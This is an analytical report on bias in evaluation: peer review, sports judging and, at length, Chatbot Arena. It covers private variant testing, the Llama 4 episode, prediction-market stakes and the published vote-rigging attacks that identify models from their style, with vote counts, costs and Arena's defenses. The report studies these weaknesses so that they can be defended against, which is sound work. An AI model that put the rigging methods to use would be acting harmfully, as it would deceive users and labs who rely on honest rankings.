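People can favor their colleagues' associates even when they have no money at stake. In 1995, 114 researchers applied for 20 fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council, and five reviewers scored each applicant's competence from 0 to 4. Wennerås and Wold had to win a court case to see the scores, which they analyzed in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997). They found that applicants with a link to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than others of the same sex with equally strong publications. The average score was about 2.3. An applicant without a link needed additional publications worth more than the average applicant's entire record to make up the difference.

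The council didn't let reviewers score applicants they were linked to, so the bonus came from the other committee members. This suggests that recusal, the usual remedy for a personal tie, wasn't enough. But the linked applicants may have had strengths that their publication records didn't capture. The estimate is also based on few people, because only about one applicant in eight had a link.

The result has held up better than its small sample would suggest. When other researchers repeated the analysis with newer applications to the Swedish council, applicants with a link to a reviewer scored about 15% higher. The other famous finding from 1997 was that women received lower scores than equally productive men. In the newer data, women scored about 10% higher.

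A related experiment measured how much authors' names and institutions influence reviewers. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin divided the reviewers for the 2017 Web Search and Data Mining conference (WSDM) into two groups, one that could see the authors' names and institutions and one that could not. Two reviewers from each group reviewed each paper. Seeing these details multiplied the odds of a recommendation to accept by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a reviewer who couldn't see them had a 20% chance of recommending a paper from a top company, seeing them would raise that to about 34%.

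This experiment is about prestige, and most of the reviewers presumably had no personal stake in the authors' success. Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh later showed that its statistical test can find bias where there is none, for instance when reviewers' scores are noisy measures of a paper's quality. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see authors' names bid differently, so the two groups didn't read comparable selections. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the exact multipliers are less certain.

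### Sports judges

Judged sports provide unusually good data because several judges score the same performance and their nationalities are known. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) uses data on almost 3,000 figure skating performances from the two seasons before a judging scandal at the 2002 Olympics. Judges ranked skaters from their own country 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges on the panel did.

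The other judges also scored a skater more generously if the skater had a compatriot on the panel. On a panel of eight, each of the seven others added about one point for every three that the compatriot added, so together they accounted for about 70% of the total advantage. Zitzewitz interprets this as a sign of vote trading. That practice was alleged in 2002, when a French judge said she had been pressured to support a Russian pair in return for a Russian vote for French ice dancers, a claim she later took back. The scores aren't direct evidence of a bargain, and they can't be used to determine which judges were right. A compatriot might sometimes correct a panel that was unfair to the skater.

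After the scandal, the International Skating Union stopped disclosing which judge gave which score, so that judges could break a corrupt promise without being caught. The advantage skaters got from having a compatriot on the panel then rose by about 20%, although chance could explain the increase. The advantage appeared only in marks that required judgment. A compatriot judge made no difference to the points for a program's difficulty, which come from a formula, or to deductions for obvious faults such as falls.

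For most skaters the advantage was too small to matter. Under the scoring system that followed, it was worth about 0.6 points on an average total of 59, while the standard deviation between competitors in a round was about 12. A bias that small can decide a close contest for a medal but won't make up for a poor performance.

Studies of other sports have confirmed the favoritism but not the trading. In a study of about 15,000 ski jumps, judges gave higher scores to jumpers from their own country, but the rest of the panel did not favor those jumpers (abstract in *Ski Jumping Judging Bias*, 2022). Favor-trading may therefore depend on how a sport picks and rewards its judges. Zitzewitz found that national skating federations tended to choose the judges with the strongest record of national bias, while ski jumping's central body chose those with the weakest.

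Judges' favoritism toward compatriots appeared to shrink after a rule change in freestyle skiing. Until the 2018/19 season, the score for a halfpipe run was the average of five judges' marks out of 100. The organizers then enlarged the panel and began to discard the highest and lowest marks. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, examined 29,383 marks from before and after the change. Before it, judges gave compatriots 0.43 points more than their colleagues did in men's events and 0.58 more in women's, enough to raise a five-judge average by about a tenth of a point. Afterward the difference was −0.10 for men and 0.21 for women, and in most of their tests it was no longer statistically significant. Discarding extremes may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed in those years, including the introduction of an automatic alert for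 marks that were far apart. Zitzewitz's *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006) warned that discarding too many marks could make vote trading easier.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

These percentages can't be applied directly to an AI contest, but some of the conditions behind them exist there too, including repeat business. A lab can buy fewer reports from Arena next month or decline to sponsor another red-teaming contest, much as a plant in Gujarat could hire a different auditor. The pressure on Arena is probably weaker than it was on the auditors, because a lab that dislikes its score can't easily switch to an equally prominent leaderboard. A contest organizer or testing firm with many competitors is in a position closer to the auditors'.

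Small expert communities also resemble the Swedish committees. The few people qualified to judge a chemical or cybersecurity attack are likely to know each other, the leading entrants and the labs' safety staff. If a panel excuses a judge from scoring a friend's submission, the other judges may still know about the friendship. The Swedish results are a reason to hide entrants' names from the whole panel where possible, and not to assume that recusal fully solves the problem. Collusion among reviewers who grade each other is a more serious version of the same problem.

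How subjective the criteria are probably matters most. In red-teaming, an attack that a judge has to interpret leaves much more room for favoritism than one that code can check, much as judges' marks in figure skating do compared with the formula for difficulty. The amount of checking seems to matter too. The largest distortions were in Gujarat, where one auditor measured each plant and hardly anyone checked the results. They were much smaller in sports, where several judges scored every performance in public view. With so few studies, this is only a rough pattern, but it suggests that a bug bounty in which one company's staff privately decide each case is more worrying than a contest with a published panel.

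Crowd leaderboards lack some of these conditions. Arena's voters don't see the models' names until they have voted, so a famous lab can't benefit from its name as authors did at WSDM, unless voters recognize its model's style. Thousands of strangers would also find it much harder to trade favors than nine skating judges who meet several times a year. Arena releases some of its votes, so outsiders can look for suspicious patterns, but this may not prevent bias, since skating judges favored their compatriots even when their scores were public.

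Blind votes do not protect against biased publication, which was the main source of distortion in the drug trials. Every trial in Oostrom's sample was double-blind, so neither patients nor clinicians knew who was taking which drug. The sponsors' drugs still looked better than they should have, because disappointing trials were less likely to be published. Selective disclosure of private variants can inflate Arena scores in the same way.

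## Did private testing distort the Chatbot Arena rankings?

When Meta launched its Llama 4 language models in early April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score from an unreleased version of one of them, Maverick, rather than the version people could download. The announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, described "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", which was high enough for second place.

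According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, testers soon noticed that Maverick did worse on other platforms than its rank suggested, even with Meta's recommended instructions. The experimental version dropped to fifth when Arena corrected for style, so its success seems to have come partly from detailed, neatly formatted answers. AINews' *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reported that Meta told TechCrunch it experiments with variants of its models, including ones optimized for chat.

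On April 8, Arena released more than 2,000 battles for public review. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what Arena expected of labs, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to update its rules and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site. The Decoder reported a few days later that this version ranked 32nd.

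Most of the 30-place drop probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two models, since chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large. The released Maverick was respectable by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models in the group's index at the time, though Arena covers a different set of models.

In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). He also criticized Meta's leadership in the interview, so he was hardly neutral, but his account fits what Meta had already acknowledged about its Arena entry.

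Arena could have prevented this problem by checking that the model it ranked was the one Meta released. But even when the two are identical, a lab can gain an advantage by testing many variants in private and releasing the one with the best score.

### The study of private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared at the end of the same month, argued that a few labs had been doing this on a large scale. Eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, an interest they disclosed. A ninth was at the Allen Institute for AI, whose models Arena also ranks. They began asking Arena questions in November 2024 because they thought the site was showing Cohere's Aya Expanse model too rarely.

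The researchers assembled records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Almost none of these records could be used to find private tests, because Arena removes private variants from the data it releases. The evidence on private testing comes from 5,864 battles that the researchers collected between January and March 2025, using a program that visited the site about 150 times a day and asked the anonymous models who they were. These visits shouldn't have affected the ranking, because Arena discards votes cast after a model reveals its identity.

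Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. The researchers found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic labs. Some of these attributions may be wrong, since models sometimes misidentify their makers, but the researchers published the code names so that labs could correct mistakes. Meta's total may also have been unusually high because the period included the run-up to Llama 4. Willison observed that Arena's users enjoy trying unreleased models, but he was surprised by the scale of the testing.

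The count of 27 private variants doesn't establish that Meta entered its highest scorer, because the researchers couldn't see the variants' scores. Some of the 27 may also have been versions of different models, since Meta launched two Llama 4 models and previewed a third. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at the NeurIPS conference reports that one provider tested 27 variants before making one model public in second place. That ranking would be expected if Meta chose its best scorer, but it doesn't prove that Meta did so.

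### What the best of 27 is worth

If a lab tests several equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high on average because of chance differences in voters and prompts.

Let F(x) be the chance that a single measured score is no higher than x. The highest of N independent scores is no higher than x only if all of them are, and the chance of that is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, or F(x)^N. The average gain from publishing the highest score is the area between the two curves:

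average gain = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so this area is positive whenever N is at least 2 and the scores contain any error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives this proof, which shows that the published score is biased upward but not by how much.

The size of the gain depends on the standard error, which is the typical chance error in one score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average gain is the standard error times a multiplier that depends only on the number of variants. The multiplier is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. It grows slowly, so most of the benefit comes from the first several variants.

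The Bradley-Terry formula gives the standard error in points. For a model that wins about half its battles, the calculation with 3,000 votes is as follows:

1. The standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√3000, or about 0.0091.
2. Near an even match, each extra point on the Arena scale raises the chance of winning by ln(10)/1600, or about 0.00144.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives a standard error of about 6.3 points.
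4. The best of 27 equal variants therefore gains about 2.00 × 6.3, or 13 points.

The same calculation gives these average gains, in points, for other numbers of variants and votes:

| Equal variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

The 3,000-vote column is close to normal practice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) puts the median number of votes for a model at launch at 3,464. With that many votes, the gain from 27 variants would be about 12 points. The same paper estimated gains of 32 to 56 points, depending on the scoring setup, but it used a sample of only 4,676 battles in all. These estimates show how much selection can matter when votes are scarce, but they would overstate its effect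 on a typical Arena launch.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a similar effect, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, compared with 14 in the table. Ties could explain the difference, because a tie counts as half a win for each side and so adds less noise than a clear win or loss.

The much larger gains that LMArena disputed came from a simulation in the paper. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that the size of the gain depended on it. The objection is correct, since doubling the spread doubles the gain. The conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues omit the disputed figures but keep a simulation in which a lab with many private entries competes against a lab with one.

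A 13-point advantage would raise a model's chance of beating an equally strong rival from 50% to about 52%. Few users would notice the difference, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

### Which part of the gain disappears

LMArena is right that new votes gradually remove the part of the gain that comes from chance. Chance raised the published model's score in its private test, but new votes don't share that bias, so the score should fall back toward its true value as people vote. The speed depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If it keeps 3,000 early votes in the calculation and adds 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of the original 13-point bias remains, or about 8 points. Reducing the bias to about 1 point takes 27,000 new votes. If Arena dropped the early votes, the bias would disappear at once.

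Fresh votes don't remove real differences between the variants. Suppose the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 6.3 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 6.3²), or about 11.8 points, and the best of them will be about 24 points above the average variant. On average, about 17 of those points reflect a real advantage and the other 7 are luck, which will fade as fresh votes come in.

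LMArena regards the lasting part of the gain as a benefit of testing, since a good benchmark should help labs find their best models. That is a fair answer for users who want to know which available model other users prefer, because the released variant wins more votes than the alternatives the lab rejected.

The Arena ranking is less satisfactory as a way to compare labs. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a simulated lab with a weaker group of models overtakes a stronger rival because it can test several models while the rival can enter only one. Labs often finish a project with several candidates that have different strengths. Those that can test privately on the Arena learn which candidate voters like most, while the others have to guess.

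The variant that wins the most votes may not be the best for other purposes. Meta advertised the score of an experimental version of Llama 4 but released another version for general use, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. But a lab can have other good reasons to release a different model, such as cost, so Meta's decision alone doesn't show that the experimental version was worse.

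### Two experiments on the live site

The researchers tested their argument on Arena using Cohere's models. In March 2025 they entered two copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the 17-point gap between the two identical models was within the range expected from chance. That is correct, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But it doesn't answer the complaint about selective disclosure, because a lab that could choose between the two results would publish 1069, which was higher by chance. With two copies and margins this wide, the formula above predicts an average gain of about 6 points from choosing the higher score.

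In the second experiment, the researchers compared two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been serious candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of 38 points or more would occur only about 3% of the time, so they probably did differ in quality, but the results are compatible with a difference of anywhere from about 4 to 72 points.

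These experiments are too small to estimate how much other labs gained, but they do show that ordinary differences between scores can move a model several places even when the model has not changed. The researchers said they limited the first experiment to two copies to avoid using too much of the volunteers' time.

### Was private testing open to everyone?

LMArena denied that it had favored large labs or followed a secret policy. It said that any lab could submit as many variants as it liked, subject to capacity, and that large labs submitted more because they developed more. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, as it had many other labs, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

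However, LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all labs could test multiple variants, which suggests the existing policy was unclear on this. A small lab reading the rules in 2024 could have learned that it could preview a new model without realizing that it could test ten versions and choose one. The researchers say Cohere learned of the practice only after complaining about how often its models appeared.

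LMArena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is good evidence that Cohere could get access once it asked. It is weaker evidence of what Cohere knew earlier, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the company had never tested a private variant before then and that it entered some of these models for the study. Most likely, access was open in principle, but labs in close contact with Arena knew more about how to use it.

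LMArena also said in its reply that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick, which Arena had ranked second while the public could get only a different version.

### Attention and removals

The paper's second complaint was that Arena showed some labs' models far more often than others. For each lab, the researchers measured the highest share of battles that any one of its models appeared in on a single day. The shares ranged from 3.3% for Reka, a small company, to 34% for Google and OpenAI. Meta reached 17.9% and xAI 22%.

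Taking the highest daily figure exaggerates the differences, much as publishing the best of several scores does. The researchers collected only about 150 battles a day, so a model that Arena showed in 10% of battles could easily reach 15% by chance on one day. A lab with more models also has more chances at a high figure. Average rates would have been more informative. But chance variation of this size can't explain a gap between 3.3% and 34%.

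LMArena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience, and that this is stated in its policy. The researchers had instead recommended a rule that Arena's organizers proposed in 2024, which would favor pairs of models whose results were most uncertain. Because Arena reweights the votes, the extra exposure shouldn't directly raise a model's score, but it does give the lab more prompts.

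The two sides also disagreed about how much exposure open models received. LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, and accused the researchers of claiming 8.8% by leaving out models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The paper reports that 41 fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and that 83 open-weight models, whose makers publish the finished model but not everything used to build it, received 29.7%. LMArena counts both groups as open, and their combined share is 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about definitions. Counting Llama and Gemma as open is reasonable, but they belong to Meta and Google, so a high share for open models doesn't mean that small developers get much of the data. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of it.

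The third complaint was that Arena had retired old models without notice. Its public code listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles, including 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones. The lack of notice is a stronger criticism than the difference between the groups, which is fairly small and might partly reflect the models' age or quality.

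Removing a model can distort the ranking if the mix of prompts changes afterward. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each language model has one fixed strength, but a language model can be good at English conversation and poor at Russian. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model removed in 2023 keeps a score based mainly on other languages, and its old battles still affect the scores of the models it was compared with.

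The researchers simulated removals with four models and two kinds of task. When one model left halfway through, just before the mix of tasks changed, the four finished in a different order than if it had stayed. In another simulation, the researchers restricted which models could meet, and the ranking no longer matched the models' true strengths. The simulations show that removals can cause errors, but the researchers invented the win rates and pairings, and they didn't show that removals had changed any particular rank on Arena.

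### Does Arena's data help labs climb?

A lab that hosts its own model can see every prompt Arena sends to it. A developer whose model is hosted elsewhere has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the conversations involving that model. Testing private variants brings a lab more prompts. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

This data could help because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. That overlap is small, but a large sample of one month's prompts also shows the kinds of question voters will ask the next month.

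To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena. They used GPT-4o to judge each copy against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
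|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that the gain was measured on Arena-Hard, which uses a fixed set of questions and an AI grader, rather than on Chatbot Arena, which uses new prompts and human votes. This is a strong objection. The researchers chose Arena-Hard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but that correlation is for models in general and might not hold for a model whose training has made it unusually good at prompts like Arena-Hard's.

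The experiment also can't distinguish overfitting from improvement. The researchers cite the slightly lower MMLU scores as a sign that the benefits didn't extend beyond Arena. But MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model could become much better at conversation without learning new facts. A better test would have used human judges and conversations from a different chat service. The results make it likely that Arena's data helps a model please people, or AI graders, on similar prompts, but they don't make it likely that the data would double the model's win rate on the live site.

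### What Arena has changed

Before publishing, the researchers sent Arena five recommendations they called urgent. By late October 2026, Arena had adopted one of them, at least on paper, and parts of others.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Arena gives private results only to the lab, which can withdraw a variant early | Refused |
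| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per lab | Labs may test several, as capacity allows, with no stated limit | Not adopted, but the permission is now public |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena can retire a model that is unavailable, outdated, or worse and more expensive than its rivals | Not adopted |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty, without favoring large labs | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments at Arena's discretion | Partly adopted |
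| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles | Adopted, if the list is complete |

The first refusal matters most for selective disclosure. Arena has a reasonable argument for confidentiality, since a lab might not test an early prototype if a bad result would become public, and users would then be unable to try it. But Arena could publish the number of variants each lab tested while keeping their names and scores private. The researchers also asked for this, and the policy doesn't provide for it.

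The policy also limits private testing by requiring that every battle include at least one public model and that at least 20% of battles be between public models only. This protects the public ranking from running short of votes, but in principle up to 80% of battles could include a private variant, and no rule prevents one lab's variants from appearing in most of those battles.

Arena's wording on sampling has become less specific. In April 2026, Arena still gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of how it might depart from equal chances. The October version mentions only adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. Arena's practice may not have changed, but the vaguer wording makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Arena is following its own rules. The list of retired models has a similar limitation, because a model that Arena has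 almost stopped showing might not count as retired.

The main new safeguard is the "preliminary" label that Arena introduced in September 2025 for scores that rest on pre-release votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena had originally planned to use such a label only when a lab tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. The final rule is broader because it covers any privately tested model, but harder to check because it gives no number of votes.

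Other rules address the Llama 4 problem. A lab that gets a score in the two weeks before general release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the version tested. Arena removes the model if it is different, or if the lab withdraws access within 30 days. These rules would prevent Meta from keeping an experimental Maverick in second place while releasing something else, but not from testing 27 variants and releasing the one voters preferred.

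Arena could remove the part of that advantage due to luck by ranking each model only on votes cast after its release. It can already exclude earlier votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. Doing the same for every privately tested model would make scores somewhat less precise at launch, but it wouldn't require any lab to reveal a private result.

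## Can voters with a stake move a crowd ranking?

Private testing can inflate a model's score even if every voter is honest. Some voters may be dishonest because they care which model wins. Employees of AI labs may own shares in the company whose model they are judging. Fans of a company may want it to beat its rivals even though they gain nothing from the result. Traders can bet on which model will come first without having any connection to its maker.

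These stakes distort the ranking only when voters can tell which model wrote which answer and let that decide their vote. There seem to be no public figures on how many of Arena's voters work for labs or bet on the results.

### Bets on first place

On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Both offer monthly contracts on the "best" or "top" AI model, which they define as the model ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard with the correction for style switched off. The rules and volumes below come from DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), which takes its trading figures from the exchanges' data feeds.

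| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What a contract names | One model | One company |
| Time of the check on December 31, 2026 | 10 a.m. Eastern | Noon Eastern |
| If ranks are tied | Higher Arena score, then more votes, then earlier release | Higher Arena score before rounding, then alphabetical order of companies |
| Volume, October 2026 | $97,000 | $4.2 million |
| Volume, August 2025 to October 2026 | $11.8 million | $202 million |

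Polymarket's busiest month was December 2025, with $36.3 million in trading volume. Volume overstates what a manipulator could win, because it counts the same money again each time a contract changes hands. Some contracts attract hardly any volume, such as a weekly one on a single Claude model that had drawn 47 traders and $2,239 when Polymarket Explorer's *Will claude-opus-4-7-thinking have the best AI model on May 8 2026* recorded it.

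Arena can give models the same rank when their margins of error overlap. A tiebreaker then settles the contract in favor of the model with the higher score, even if the gap is a fraction of a point. On November 24, 2026, the top three models had scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523. All three were Google's, so their order made no difference to Polymarket's traders, but it would determine who got paid on Kalshi.

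A manipulated ranking also has to last only until the exchange checks it. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the terms of its contract on the top model, excludes any revision made after the contract expires. If Arena found and removed fraudulent votes the next day, the corrected ranking would not change the payout.

Something similar happened with a music chart in June 2026, according to Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*. A song called "Earrings" jumped to the top of Spotify's daily US chart while Kalshi was offering a contract on whether the singer would have a number one that month. Traders had put the chance at about 2.5%. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams it considered artificial and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid out. Nobody has shown that the people behind the streams had placed bets. Castle sells bot detection, so it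 has an interest in publicizing such cases.

### Has anyone done it?

There is a documented incentive to rig Arena's ranking, but no documented case of successful manipulation. Arena's organizers said in early 2025 that they knew of no attempts. An anonymous forum poster has since claimed to have voted with a script and profited on the prediction markets, and people replying to the post put the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. Arena responded that its defenses would defeat such a script. Neither the poster nor Arena seems to have published the votes that would show whether the script worked.

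There is better evidence that people with inside knowledge of AI companies trade on it, though no known case involves a ranking. OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not say what the employee had bet on. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four Polymarket accounts together made more than $13,000 in December 2025 by betting on the release date of GPT-5.2. Another account had made more than $150,000 on the launch window for Gemini 3.0, according to Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*. Observers suspected that the account was linked to Google, but no regulator had charged anyone over its later, larger bets on Google's search data.

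Insiders could profit from Arena's ranking without voting, by betting on which company will lead at the end of the month. When a lab tests a private variant, its staff may see the score before the public does, and they know when the model will come out. Arena's own staff know more, since they see every lab's private results and decide when to add a model to the ranking.

Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena* reproduces the rules of one contract on Arena scores. Employees of the organization that supplies the result may not trade, nor may anyone with important non-public information. Neither rule clearly covers an outsider who bets on a model and then votes for it dishonestly, although a general ban on market manipulation might.

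### Why hiding the names may not be enough

A fan of Google has to recognize Google's models to favor them. Even when Arena hides the names, a model's habits of wording, length and layout can identify it.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how recognizable models are from their answers. The researchers came from Google, which has models in the ranking, and from several universities, including Berkeley, where Arena began. They trained simple software on answers from 22 models to tell whether an answer came from a particular one, using little more than word counts. With well-chosen questions, it was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Asking a model to identify itself also worked more than 90% of the time, but Arena discards votes from conversations that reveal a model's identity.

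People can probably recognize models too, though less reliably. Castle describes a small informal test on Arena in which asking similar questions repeatedly soon made differences between Google's and Anthropic's answers noticeable. Arena makes this learning easier by revealing the models' names after each vote.

Voters who only occasionally recognize a model could still shift its score. Suppose 5% of voters are fans of one company, and they recognize its model in three battles out of ten. They always vote for it in those three and vote honestly in the rest, where it wins half the time. The model then wins 65% of its battles with fans and 50% with everyone else, or 50.75% overall, which raises its score by about five points. If rival companies have equally devoted fans, most of the effect cancels out, but collecting more votes won't remove the rest.

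Labs have the least need to guess which answers came from their own models. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who has worked on online abuse, points out that a lab hosting its own model could check whether that model produced an answer on Arena, and Arena couldn't detect the check. He doesn't accuse any lab of this. He also argues that Arena has no incentive to report suspicious voting by a lab, because it depends on the labs for early access to their models. This makes a lack of reports from Arena weaker evidence that no such voting has happened. However, Arena helped Huang and colleagues study its weaknesses and let them publish the results.

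### How many votes it would take

Huang and colleagues used about 1.7 million past Arena votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to be in the battle. They assumed the attacker recognized models with 95% accuracy. None of the simulated votes reached the real site.

| Change in the target's rank | Real votes the target already had | Attacker's votes | Battles the attacker had to enter |
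|---|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 1st to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The paper's headline figure of roughly a thousand votes understates the work involved, because Arena picks the pairs and a given model appeared in only about one battle in 65. An attacker would have to go through tens of thousands of battles to cast those votes, which gives Arena more chances to notice the attack.

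The simulated attacks needed more votes when the target already had many, because of how Arena calculates scores. If a model wins half its battles, adding k false wins to its n existing votes raises its win rate by k/(2(n + k)). Closing an 11-point gap, like the one between Google's top two models in November, takes a rise of about 1.6 percentage points, or false wins equal to about 3.3% of the existing votes. That is around 110 false wins for a model with 3,464 votes, the median at launch, and around 650 for one with 20,000. This estimate is rough because it ignores the weights Arena gives to different battles, but it suggests that new models are the easiest targets, especially since Arena has tended to show them more often.

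An attacker can change a target model's rank on Chatbot Arena by voting in battles between other models, as Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. This is possible because Arena estimates all its scores together. If the model just above the target loses a battle, for example, the target may overtake it. The researchers compared an attacker who used every battle to influence the target's rank with one who acted only when the target was present.

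Another test used about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. Of these, 90% served as the existing record, and the rest represented other people voting during the attack. With 20,000 rigged votes and perfect recognition, the attacker who used every battle raised the target by about ten places on average, and the other attacker by about four. One model rose five or six places even when it never appeared in a battle. In a further test, adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place.

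The researchers also tried a harder case, with 25 models, about 23,000 real votes and software that sometimes misidentified the models. An attacker who had the record of past votes gained about five places on average, while one who had only the public scores gained about three. The data that critics need to check Arena's rankings can therefore also help an attacker.

Min and colleagues write that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's rank. This figure is not directly comparable with Huang's thousand, because Min's team counts every battle the attacker uses, while Huang's team counts only votes for or against the target. Min's main tests also used fairly weak models, including one that started in 92nd place. Scores are often close together in the middle of a long ranking, so gaining ten places there isn't the same as taking first place from a leading lab.

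Both studies used data from January 2025 or earlier, and neither can give the price of an attack on Arena today.

### Bot checks and logins

When Huang and colleagues reported the problem in August 2024, Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and some detection of malicious users. By early 2025 it was adding login and another test to tell people from bots. These measures can make rigging unprofitable, though still possible.

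If a trader spends $10,000 on 20-cent contracts and rigging raises the chance of winning from 20% to 70%, the expected payout rises from $10,000 to $35,000. The rigging is therefore worth up to $25,000 to that trader. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if Arena had no defenses, nearly all of it for building the software that recognizes models. If Arena refused to count repeated prompts, they estimated that each new prompt would cost an attacker about $2.20. The 45,000 battles needed to move a model from second to first would then cost $99,000, more than the total traded on Kalshi's October 2026 contracts.

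The $99,000 figure is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that an attacker must retrain the software for each prompt, but Min and colleagues found that their software still worked on prompts it had not been trained on. It correctly identified 22 to 30 out of 30 real answers from Arena, depending on the model and the prompts.

Limits on voting help most when accounts are hard to get. If each account were limited to 50 battles a day, an attacker would need 30 accounts to complete 45,000 battles in a month, or about 130 to do so in a week. Requiring login makes accounts harder to get, though it may also deter honest visitors who want to stay anonymous. Neither login nor a bot check stops a lab's employees or a company's fans from voting with their own accounts. Outsiders can see whether the site requires login, but not how many fake accounts it fails to block.

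### Filtering the votes

In July 2025, Arena strengthened two filters applied after voting. One limits how many votes count from the most frequently repeated prompts, and removes about 10% of all votes. The other uses a language model to find conversations in which the user tried to learn a model's identity, and flags less than 4% of votes. The filters make the simplest attacks harder, but both would miss a vote from someone who recognized a model by its answer to an ordinary question.

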